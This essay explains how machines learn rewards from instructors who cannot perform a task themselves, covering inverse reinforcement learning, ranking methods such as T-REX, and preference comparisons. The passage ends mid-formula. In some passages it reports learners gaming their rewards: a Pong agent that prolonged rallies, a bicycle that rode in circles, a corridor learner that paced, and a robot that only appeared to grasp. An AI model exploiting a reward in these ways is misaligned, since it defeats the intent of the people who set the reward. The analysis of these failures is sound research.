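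The experiment shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on when she has to answer. In the two longest films, where the ball had come very close to the basket, the watchers and novices made almost no mistakes. Someone who cannot shoot could therefore make very few errors in rewarding a learner for successful shots, as long as she labels each shot when the ball arrives. Labels for the throwing movement would reach the learner earlier and make its search easier, but of the three groups only the professionals could have given them reliably.

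## How does judging differ from demonstrating?

An instructor can also convey what she wants by attempting the task herself while a machine observes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a reward that would explain what she did, then practises the task to earn that reward. She doesn't have to judge anything, but the method relies on an assumption about how well she performs. If that assumption overestimates her skill, the machine may infer that she wanted the results she got.

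### Working back from behaviour to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered a demonstrator who always acts optimally. They started with the demonstrator's policy and looked for rewards under which no other policy would earn more, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy.

Suppose that a driver can be in her lane, in the wrong lane or against the barrier, and that she chooses every second which of the three to be in next. She always chooses her lane. If V is the value of a state when she continues like this, her choice is optimal as long as

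V(lane) ≥ V(wrong lane) and V(lane) ≥ V(barrier).

Wherever she is now, she will be in her lane from the next second onwards, so these values differ only in the present reward. The conditions reduce to R(lane) ≥ R(wrong lane) and R(lane) ≥ R(barrier). For any number of states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the condition is

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

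R lists the reward of each state, P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's action, and Pₐ holds those under the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals V, the list of state values. So the formula requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

Many rewards satisfy this. The driver's behaviour fits rewards of 1, −1 and −1 for the three positions, but it also fits 1, 0.99 and −50, and even 0, 0 and 0, because every policy is optimal when every reward is 0. Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*. To choose among the candidates, they preferred rewards that made the demonstrator's action much better than the next best, and rewards that were small and mostly zero.

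These preferences produce a definite answer, but they can't recover information that the behaviour never contained. A driver who always keeps her lane never has to choose between entering the wrong lane and hitting the barrier, so her driving doesn't show which she thinks is worse, though she could easily say if asked.

### Matching the demonstrator's habits

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train a learner without settling which reward is correct. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features φ might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in, while the weights w are unknown. The expected return is then

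w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π), measure how much of each feature the policy produces, with later moments counting less. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return is within ε of hers for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores it by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to its collection. The algorithm repeats these steps until no weights let the demonstrator outscore every policy in the collection by more than ε. A mixture of the collected policies then closely matches her feature expectations.

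To test this, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles in a simple highway simulator. The learner picked up all five, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 in the learned driving. For the careful style, the figures were 0 and 0.0001.

Matching a demonstrator's feature expectations is a drawback when she drives badly, because the learner will leave its lane about as much as she does. Abbeel and Ng allow for a demonstrator who tries to maximise her reward without succeeding, but they guarantee the learner's performance only relative to hers.

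Their driving test also included some judging. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they inspected the resulting policies and picked one. An instructor who drives badly could do the same and might pick one that drives better than she does. The improvement would then come from her ability to recognise good driving, not from her demonstration.

### Allowing for mistakes

Since hardly anyone acts optimally, many researchers assume instead that demonstrators are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better actions more often than worse ones:

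P(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the action's value according to the demonstrator's own wishes, and β measures how reliably she picks valuable actions. If steering left is worth 1 more than steering right and β is 2, the odds in favour of left are e² to 1, so she steers left about 88 per cent of the time. She would choose at random if β were 0 and almost always take the best action if β were very large. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a model of this kind for real driving and navigation data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect.

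The model handles occasional slips well. But if β is positive, a better action is always more likely than a worse one, so the model cannot represent someone who usually gets a particular thing wrong.

Imagine a bend where the driver wants to steer left. She misreads it and steers left on only 40 laps out of 100, and right on the other 60. Dividing one probability by the other gives

0.4/0.6 = exp(β[Q(left) − Q(right)]),

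and therefore

Q(left) − Q(right) = ln(0.4/0.6)/β ≈ −0.41/β.

If β is 1, steering right appears to be worth 0.41 more to her than steering left, and if β is 2, about 0.20 more. Any positive β implies that she prefers right, when she actually wants to steer left but often fails. If β is −1, left appears to be worth 0.41 more, which is correct, and the model fits the data equally well. Another ten thousand laps wouldn't determine the sign of β, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the 40 per cent.

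In practice, a program fits one reward to her driving on the whole track. If she steers correctly at most bends, those bends can outweigh this one. But they can't correct a mistake she makes everywhere, such as always turning too late, and an instructor who cannot do the task is likely to make mistakes of that kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar theoretical result that, even with unlimited data, the noisily rational model is only sure to lead to the right policies if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most frequently.

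### Why watching cannot separate wishes from skill

The problem also arises in other models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns her wishes into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

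Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some possible planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. The table gives five explanations of the driver's steering, and all five predict the same key press at each bend.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To stay in her lane (R) | She tries to, with her particular mistakes (p) |
| To leave her lane (−R) | She acts as p would for the opposite wish (−p) |
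| Nothing (a reward of 0 everywhere) | She steers this way whatever she wants |
| To press exactly the keys she presses | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid pressing exactly those keys | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Most people would pick the explanation at the top and call the others contrived. A natural justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this justification by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

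Occam's razor favours the contrived explanations. A program for "she wants nothing and steers this way regardless" needs little more than a description of her steering. The program for the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify what she wants and how her mistakes distort it. The explanation that she wants to leave her lane is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so its program is about equally long, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish her wish from its exact opposite.

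The near-tie between R and −R follows directly, as long as the programming language can express a minus sign and similar operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than contrived ones, citing how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the sizes of such effects. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the near-tie is enough to prevent the observer from inferring what the bad driver wants.

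Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found can sometimes be resolved by observing more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can recover the reward of a certain kind of noisy agent by seeing it act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. But the observer must know in advance how the agent turns rewards into actions, and an observer of a poor performer doesn't know this.

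People do this kind of guessing all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. These wishes are opposites, but both lead her to call. An onlooker who watched her play other hands would soon form a view, but he would be relying on assumptions about what people are like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. They don't despair at their result, which they take as proof that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

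### What a label adds

Now suppose the driver moves to the passenger seat and labels each moment at the bend with +1 or −1. The data no longer include her steering, so her misreading of the bend can't distort them. She can also label situations she would never get into herself, or could never get out of. The Gradient gives the example of a figure running in a physics simulator. People can easily tell whether it is running correctly, but they would find it almost impossible to specify the movements of all its joints.

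Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to labelling to some extent, because giving a label is also behaviour. An instructor who wanted the car out of its lane and labelled everything backwards would produce the same labels as one who wanted it in its lane and labelled correctly. Training on labels therefore needs its own normative assumption, that the instructor can recognise what she wants and labels it +1. If she called the car's correct position at the bend good only 40 per cent of the time, a reward model trained as in the steering experiment would give it 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which is again the wrong sign for something she wants.

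So instead of assuming that she drives well, we assume that she sees well and labels sincerely. For lane-keeping, this is a better assumption. It is also easier to check, since somebody can show her images in which the car's position is known and count her errors. To check the assumption about her driving, they would have to know what she was trying to do each time she pressed a key. Changing the assumption helps much less in a field like grammar, where poor performers also tend to be poor judges.

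Demonstrations still have a practical advantage, because recordings may already exist, whereas someone has to produce labels. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn from demonstrations that require less skill from the demonstrator.

### Ranking poor attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, criticise inverse reinforcement learning for limiting the learner to the demonstrator's level. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of attempts ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better-ranked attempts receive higher totals. The training uses a standard model of how people choose between two options. A learner then practises using that reward.

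The learner can do better than the best attempt if the reward captures why some attempts are better. Suppose a simulated robot covers 5, 10 and 15 metres in three attempts. A reward for forward speed explains why the longer attempts rank higher, and a learner that maximises speed may go much further than 15 metres. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that would give all three attempts the same total.

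In tests with three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used as few as nine ranked demonstrations, all of them poor. They cut the demonstrations into 50-step pieces and trained on 5,000 random pairs of pieces, so even a short ranking provided many comparisons. Across these robots and a set of Atari games, the learner often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

T-REX could handle the case of the driver at the bend. If she ranks the laps on which she steered left above the others, the learned reward will favour steering left, however rarely she did it. But ranking is a form of judging, so T-REX still needs an instructor who can tell good attempts from bad ones. In the robot tests, the attempts came from saved stages of a learner trained on the true reward, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores, so the tests don't show whether a poor performer can rank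 attempts well. T-REX may still work if the instructor makes some mistakes, since Brown and colleagues report that it also worked with a significant amount of ranking noise.

A second method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, point out that ranking is tedious and error-prone, and that some people cannot perform well because they lack precision or timing or have an impairment. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy take more and more random actions. It ranks the noisier attempts as worse and passes the ranking to T-REX. This requires the demonstrator to be better than random and the copy to get steadily worse as the noise increases. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX's learners also significantly outperformed the demonstrator.

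At the bend, however, the second requirement fails. The copy steers left 40 per cent of the time, and that share rises towards 50 per cent as coin tosses replace more of its choices. Steering left then becomes more common in the attempts that D-REX ranks as worse, so D-REX lowers the reward for it and again treats the driver's mistake as her wish. D-REX would also have learned little about lanes from the demonstrations in the steering experiment, because the driver ignored the lane marks and features that are equally common at every level of noise have no effect on its ranking.

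Brown and colleagues also proved when a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. It is enough that

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

where J* is the best possible return, J_D is the demonstrator's average return and ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learner's feature expectations and those of the best policy. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 1, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best return by more than 1. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but she may also make the reward harder to learn, which increases ε.

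They also give a mathematical reason why rankings help. A comparison between two attempts rules out every reward that would put them in the wrong order. If the comparisons were random, each would halve the remaining ambiguity, so about seven would remove 99 per cent of the total. Random comparisons of this kind aren't available in practice, so the figure only illustrates how much information a comparison can carry.

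*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that T-REX needs too much expert ranking, and that noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex tasks. It proposes an alternative that uses demonstrations from people of differing ability and infers how skilled they are.

### Estimating skill as well as wishes

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) describes a robot that infers a person's skill and wishes together. The robot models the person as noisily rational, with a *temperature* that represents lack of skill. A higher temperature means more random choices (the reverse of β above). The robot first treats all combinations of temperature and reward weights as equally likely. After each demonstration, it raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the person's actions well.

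In simulations, the error measures were on average about a hundred times smaller than when the robot made incorrect assumptions about the person's skill and preferences. But the simulated people behaved as the model predicts.

The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by adding assumptions. Its temperatures are positive, so a better action is always more likely. Its reward weights cannot be negative, so the desirable features are fixed from the start. If the only feature is being in the lane and steering left leads there, the robot cannot infer that the driver at the bend prefers to steer right. The closest it can get to her 40 per cent is 50 per cent, which means either that she has no skill or that she doesn't care about the lane. Only better driving elsewhere could show the robot that she cares.

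Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict a task's reward from demonstrations, using examples from many tasks whose rewards are already known. If drivers in the training examples wanted to go left but usually went right, the network can learn that going right is a sign of wanting to go left. It did almost as well as possible on an existing test with flawed demonstrators. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

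This is the most convincing answer to the ambiguity, because the training examples show how demonstrators' behaviour relates to what they want. But somebody has to know the rewards for the training tasks, and new demonstrators have to make the same sorts of mistakes as the earlier ones. An instructor who fails in an unusual way could still mislead the network.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

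A beginner's mistakes are easier to interpret if she is improving. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could learn from watching a novice whose progress was noisy. Later attempts tend to be better, so their order in time can replace a ranking. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically what an observer can infer from someone who is improving.

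In one model, the beginner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer who sees only her actions can then work out what is best by assuming at each step that her latest action in that situation was the right one. The total loss from his guesses is only slightly greater than the loss from her own mistakes. But no method can guarantee that he learns how good the other actions are. If a driver ends up always steering left at a bend, the observer knows that left is best, but not whether steering right would be a slight nuisance or a disaster.

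In the other model, the beginner's estimates of the rewards become accurate, but her choices remain noisily rational. She still makes small mistakes more often than serious ones, so the observer can work out the sizes of the rewards from how often she takes each action, but he has to know β and the sum of all the rewards.

Both models describe people who eventually get most things right. A driver who still steers left on only 40 of 100 laps after years of practice fits neither model. Her loss at the bend never shrinks, and a noisily rational driver with accurate estimates would steer left more often than right. The order of her attempts wouldn't help T-REX either, because her later laps are no better than her earlier ones.

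## How does scoring each moment differ from choosing between two attempts?

T-REX learned from rankings of existing attempts. An instructor can also compare attempts while the learner is still practising, so she judges what it has most recently learned to do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained learners this way to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Their instructors only chose between short video clips, without giving demonstrations or scores.

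### From choices to a reward

Each clip shows one to two seconds of the learner's behaviour. The instructor picks the better of two clips, calls them equally good or says that she cannot compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A reward model gives every frame a reward, and the clips' totals, R₁ and R₂, predict her choice:

P(she picks clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the totals are 6 and 4, the chance that she picks the first clip is

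e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model gave to the instructor's actual choice. This penalty is 0.13 if she picks the first clip and 2.13 if she picks the second, so a surprising choice changes the model much more. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each clip, which moves the two totals closer together.

Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Suppose both clips have 25 frames and the model adds 1 to the reward of every frame. The totals rise from 6 and 4 to 31 and 29, and the probability is still 0.88. The choices therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, which matters when attempts can end early. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero and scaled them to a constant spread.

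They also allowed for careless answers. If the two clips' totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a probability of only about 0.00005 of being chosen, so a single mistaken answer could distort the model. They therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random, which keeps the probability of either choice at 5 per cent or above.

The instructor keeps answering questions while the learner practises with the model's rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose the questions by training several reward models on different samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this made the results worse. Asking new questions during practice was more important. When they collected all the choices at the start, a learner playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long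 rallies. The steering experiment ran a similar risk because its labels all came from a single session.

### What the choices taught

| Task | Human choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, and as good as the true reward or better on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
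| Running on one leg | 800 | Forward movement on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

For most of the robot tasks and for the Atari games, the instructors were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Their choices were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as choices computed from the true reward, except in one robot task where the human choices worked better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, which helped it learn.

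In the Atari games, learning from human choices usually worked about as well as learning from the computer's choices, or slightly worse. With human choices, the learner never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, it did better than an ordinary learner with the true reward. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so in effect they were judging progress without being asked for a score. Each task had only one training run with human choices, so small differences between tasks mean little.

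Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the learner collected about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

The backflip experiment is better evidence than the steering experiment that an instructor can teach a task they cannot perform. Controlling a one-legged robot's joints to make it do a backflip would be very hard for a person, and nobody demonstrated one. But the instructors were the researchers, and they judged the finished flips by eye. The Atari contractors could probably play the games to some extent, but Christiano and colleagues didn't test how well.

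### What the two methods share

Scoring moments and choosing between clips both rely on someone who can judge the task instead of a skilled performer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies comparisons as a form of evaluation for this reason. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already argued for comparisons in *APRIL* (2012), using the example of robot swarms. An expert may know what the whole swarm should do but be unable to demonstrate it or write a reward for each robot, so she is "only able to judge and rank" what the robots do.

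*Programming by Feedback*, a later paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), orders methods by the expertise they demand. Giving a reward to any possible state demands the most, followed by demonstrating the task, correcting an attempt and ranking two attempts. By this ordering, the steering instructor's job required the most expertise.

The ordering makes sense for an engineer who has to write a reward for every state. In medicine, for example, she would have to put a number on a patient's death, and only trial and error would show her how that number affects treatment. The ordering makes less sense for the steering instructor, who said whether the car on the screen was in its lane and labelled only a sample of states, all of them easy to judge.

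### How much an answer contains

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. A label of good or bad also carries at most one bit, but the steering instructor could give labels much faster. She labelled about 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, while the backflip took 900 choices in a little under an hour. The difference in information is smaller than these counts suggest, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the car crossed the edge of its lane every five seconds, her label would have changed only about 600 times.

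A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) cites an older review of experiments in which people conveyed 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging something that varied in one respect. That is enough to distinguish about three to fifteen levels, so a 100-point scale would suggest more precision than people's ratings have.

Scoring each moment also records whether a clip is good or bad on its own, which a choice between two clips does not. If both clips show the car in the wrong lane, an instructor who scores them can label every frame −1. An instructor who chooses between them can only call them equal, as she would for two clips of perfect driving. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparisons with other clips.

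### Which moment gets the credit

Suppose the car starts a clip in the wrong lane, passes under a bridge and moves into the correct lane. In a second clip, it stays in the wrong lane on an open road. An instructor who labels frames marks exactly when the driving improved. An instructor who chooses between the clips picks the first, but from that choice the reward model could learn to reward either the correct lane or the bridge. Ruling out the bridge takes more choices, including some with clips that show both bridges and bad driving.

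Shorter clips reduce this ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues found that matching their results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. The model learned more from each longer clip, but less from each frame in it. The preprint, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that people needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened.

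*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more favourable to choices between single states, describing them as easy to collect and potentially a richer training signal. This could well be true when one image shows everything that matters, as in lane-keeping. It is less plausible for a backflip, because a photograph of an upside-down robot doesn't show whether it is about to land or crash.

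### Zero, scale and contradictions

Labels of +1 and −1 set both the zero point and the scale of the reward. Choices between two clips don't set the zero point, and they set the scale only through how consistently the instructor chooses. If she picks one clip over another 88 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 2. If she always picks it, the estimated difference can grow without limit unless training limits it. A large difference doesn't necessarily mean that she cares a great deal, because she might always prefer a slightly smoother turn.

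Comparing longer clips can reveal more about how much worse one mistake is than another. Suppose an instructor prefers a clip with ten frames in the wrong lane to one with a single frame against the barrier, and the rest of both clips shows good driving. If she judges each clip by the sum of its frames, she must consider a frame against the barrier more than ten times as bad as a frame in the wrong lane. Choices between single frames would show only that the barrier is worse.

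Scores directly show how large a difference in quality is, but only if the numbers reflect real differences. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which is about feedback on a model's responses to prompts, notes that 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5. It proposes asking people how much they would pay for an improvement, on the grounds that five dollars is worth five times as much as one. Money gives people a common unit, but five dollars can mean much more to one labeller than to another.

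Choices can also contradict each other. This can happen when an instructor compares three laps, two at a time, by lane position, smoothness and speed, and prefers whichever lap is better on two of those three criteria.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane position | A | B | C |
| Smoothness | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

She applies the same rule every time, yet she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward can reproduce these preferences, because A's total would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) studies methods that learn from such preferences without first reducing them to a reward, and describes them as promising for long tasks. If she scored each lap instead, this contradiction couldn't arise, but she would have to decide how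 much speed to trade for smoothness.

### Ratings and choices in practice

Kharyal and colleagues describe a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people who rated single attempts used less mental effort and had more success with the task than people who chose between two. In Kharyal and colleagues' own study, participants rated two robot tasks and reported a low mental workload, but how they rated varied substantially from person to person.

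An instructor's standards can also change. An attempt she rates "good" while the learner keeps falling over may get only "neutral" a week later. When she compares two clips side by side, the change affects how she judges both, so her choice may stay the same.

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, handles some of this variation by using only the order of the ratings. It takes one attempt from each rating class, ranks the attempts by their predicted returns and penalises the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three attempts have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, about 0.67. In simulations, R4 could outperform existing methods based on ratings or on choices. With human ratings, it beat an earlier ratings method. It achieves this by ignoring the distances between ratings, so it loses some of the information that distinguishes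 a score from a choice.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Ratings and choices were both competitive. The best results generally came from scoring groups of similar moments and from choosing between such groups. This suggests that judging moments can help whether the instructor scores or chooses. But a computer derived all the feedback from the true reward, so the results don't show which kind people give more accurately.

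Christiano and colleagues preferred choices mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, though they don't report measurements of this. They also tested perfect scores for whole clips, supplied by a computer. On the robot tasks the learner still did much better with choices, so human inconsistency cannot explain that result. They suggest that scores were hard for the model to predict because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither choices nor scores were consistently better. The steering labels were also just signs, so this objection to scores hardly applies to them.

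A consistent choice can still differ from the official reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers pairs of clips with each clip's total reward on the screen. When the clip with the higher total looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers preferred the other one. That choice is right if the goal is graceful movement, but an instructor who cannot do the task may also reject a good technique because it looks odd.

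### Delay and effort

An instructor who scores a moving car reacts late. If she takes half a second to notice that it has left its lane, then at ten frames a second, five frames get the wrong label. TAMER, an earlier method in which people score the learner as it acts, allows for this delay by spreading each score over the last few actions. Choosing between recorded clips avoids the problem because her answer applies to the whole clip, however long she thinks about it. She could also label recorded frames at her own pace, but she would lose much of the speed of live scoring.

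Each of Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human choices took between half an hour and five hours of human time. In the preprint, they estimated that 5,000 choices cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. Longer clips cost more to compare. They estimated that comparing whole attempts, as Akrour and colleagues did, would have taken about ten times as much human time per choice.

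### Forms in between

Daniel and colleagues had a human score whole attempts. They treated her as "an expert in evaluating task executions", not as someone who could perform the task, but they expected her scores to be noisy. Their reward model therefore estimated its own uncertainty, and the human scored an attempt only when the model's uncertainty about it was too high.

They tested this with a robot hand that had to pick up a small, heavy box without seeing it. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts, and the expert could give scores between −1,000 and 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp every time, with 6, 12 and 27 scores. The last trial needed more because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find another grasp. A reward the researchers wrote by hand also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep it the right way round. The robot needed so few scores partly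 because the reward model used fingertip forces instead of images, so it had far less to learn than the steering model.

In a simulated reaching task, Daniel and colleagues compared scores with demonstrations. When the arm had to pass through two points, five demonstrations gave better results than five scores (994 against 971 out of a possible 1,000). With twenty of each, scores gave slightly better results, at 999 against 996. At first, a demonstration provides more information than a score, but someone has to be able to give one.

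Another compromise keeps the comparison but also records how strong the preference is. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let the instructor answer with any value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. "Weak" in the title refers to a mild preference, not to the instructor's skill. They report that simulated robots earned higher rewards than with plain choices, and that having a second model predict some of the answers reduced human inputs by up to 30 per cent.

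However, a program stood in for the human and based the strengths on the better clip's reward alone. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. For clips worth 0.90 and 0.88, the program gives a strength of 0.95 in favour of the first. For clips worth 0.20 and 0, it gives only 0.60, although the gap is ten times as large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these strengths imply differences of 2.9 and 0.4, so the near-tie looks like much the larger gap. The results are therefore poor evidence that people can say how much better one clip is. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wilde and colleagues in which graded comparisons did outperform plain choices.

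*Programming by Feedback* keeps the plain choice and models the instructor's competence instead. The learner shows a new attempt, and she says whether it is better than the best one so far. If the true difference in value, z, is larger than a threshold δ, she always answers correctly. For smaller differences,

P(she prefers the new attempt) = (δ + z)/(2δ).

When δ is 1 and the new attempt is better by 0.5, she prefers it 75 per cent of the time. A less competent instructor has a larger δ. Since δ is unknown, the program averages over a range of values and lets δ change from one answer to the next. As a result, one bad mistake can't rule out the correct explanation of her other answers.

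Akrour and colleagues tested this with simulated instructors in a grid of 25 positions, where the program needed about 30 answers. The instructors' error rates depended partly on which attempts they were asked to compare. When the program underestimated an instructor's competence, it learned more slowly from the answers. It therefore kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart, and the instructor made more mistakes.

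The model can represent an instructor who is often unsure, but not one who is usually wrong. If the new attempt is better, the formula gives her at least a 50 per cent chance of preferring it. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot tell whether an instructor's answers fit her goal or are only consistent with each other. Plain Bradley–Terry training has the same limit, as does the noisily rational model of the driver at the bend. OpenAI warns that its method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition", and one robot learned only to look as if it were grasping an object.

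### Which form suits an instructor who cannot perform the task?

Scoring each moment suits the instructor when she can judge the driving against something visible in the scene, such as lane markings. The markings stay the same from day to day, and two instructors can agree on them without discussing what counts as good driving. Her labels then show where the driving went wrong, and getting thousands of them outweighs the delay in her reactions.

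Choosing between two attempts is better than scoring each moment when the instructor can see an improvement but has no fixed standard to measure it by. Few people could say whether a robot's half-finished backflip deserves a 4 or a 6, yet they can often see which of two attempts is closer to a proper backflip. The clips she compares should be long enough to show the difference. If she cannot judge a sauce until it is finished, she has to compare finished sauces and leave the learner to work out which step spoiled the worse one.

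A score for the whole attempt makes sense when attempts are slow or expensive, as with a physical robot, and the instructor can tell several levels of quality apart. Whatever the task, she needs some kind of absolute label for danger. If she only picks the milder of two crashes, the learner cannot tell that she would accept neither.

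## What does a moment-by-moment judgement measure?

Suppose the car is in the wrong lane and has just begun to turn towards the correct lane when the instructor says "good". She could mean at least four things, and each calls for a different learning algorithm.

| What "good" means | How a learner should use it | Verdict on the turning car |
|---|---|---|
| This state is desirable | Add up the verdicts over time | Bad, because it is still in the wrong lane |
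| This action is the best one in the long run | Take the action with the highest predicted verdict now | Good |
| This action is better than what the learner usually does | Make the action more likely | Good at first, but neutral once the learner always turns here |
| The task has advanced | Treat the verdict as the difference between two levels of progress | Good |

In the steering experiment, "good" meant the state was desirable, and the instructor had a clear rule for it. People who praise and scold a learner rarely decide which meaning they intend. If the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning, the learner can fail even though every judgement was right.

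### A learner that never arrives

Consider a corridor with the goal four steps away. The task ends when the learner gets there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The instructor rewards progress by giving 1 for every step forward and 0 for every step back. If the learner adds up these rewards, walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44.

Pacing to and fro, one step forward and one step back for ever, earns

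1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

So the learner paces. It would do better still to walk three steps and pace just short of the goal, which earns about 6.16. The instructor was right that each forward step advanced the task, but she didn't charge for the steps back. If each of those costs 1, pacing earns only

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53,

and the learner walks to the goal.

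She could offer a bonus for reaching the goal instead, but it would have to be large. To get the learner to enter the goal from the last position before it, the bonus must exceed about 3.7 when γ is 0.9 and about 49 when γ is 0.99.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. One of their examples was a simulated bicycle whose designers had rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and which learned to ride in circles. They asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Their answer was to give every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and to pay the learner for changes in it:

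extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

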